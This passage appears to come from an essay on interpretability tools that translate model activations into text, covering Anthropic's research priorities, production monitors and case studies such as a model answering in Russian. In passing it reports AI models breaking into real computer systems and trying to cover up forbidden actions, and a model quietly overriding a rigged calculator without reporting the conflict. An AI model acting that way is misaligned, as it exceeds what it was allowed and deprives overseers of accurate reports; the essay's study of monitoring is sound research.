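Anthropic is now relying more on such tools, despite these problems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. In December 2026 the team said it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was finding the translation of activations into text tractable.

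Lindsey also gives reasons that depend less on how well either method works. Claude and other models had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the evidence on false claims, which do less damage when a description only prompts someone to investigate. Compute also limits how widely the tools can be used. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that their tool wrote about 500 tokens for each activation, which made it impractical to describe every token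 in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither decision shows that networks lack well-defined features. A team may stop looking for them because the search is slow and other work is more urgent.

### A description with no feature attached

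A verbaliser gives researchers a possible content without identifying its vehicle, whereas a latent is a possible vehicle whose content they still have to work out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given description. From a correct description, researchers learn that the activation carries certain information, but not which direction carries it or whether the same direction does so elsewhere.

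A verbaliser's descriptions can still lead to a discovery, though not of a feature. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. They had discovered the cause of the behaviour, and the examples were evidence for it that didn't depend on the verbaliser.

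In another case, the researchers did find features afterwards. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then traced how latents affected the answer. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before the calculator returned its result, and it affected the answer more than a latent for numbers ending in 92.

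The tool's single step therefore completed only half of the discovery. It supplied an idea, and the researchers established by other means that the idea was true of the model. This is the order of a what-that discovery, except that the idea came from a language model instead of a theory. The language model also produced many false ideas, and nobody could tell which were false by reading the description alone.

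These tools meet Kuhn's condition for the two halves of discovery to happen together, because their categories are ready in advance. The verbaliser learns to write from summaries in ordinary English, and the training penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. It can combine familiar words in unexpected ways, as it did when it connected an English message with Russian. But if it were given an activation for one of AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts, it would still have to produce a few passages of English, and it would probably describe the nearest familiar idea.

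A poor reconstruction might then be the only sign that a description has missed something. Even the best Claude tools left about a fifth of the variation in activations unexplained. Some of that variation may represent things people have no words for, but the descriptions may also have been too short or the reconstructor imperfect. The garbled text from the early training runs may also have conveyed things people have no words for. The reconstructor could recover more of the activations from it, though human readers learned less, and researchers do not know whether any of what it conveyed would have been new to them.
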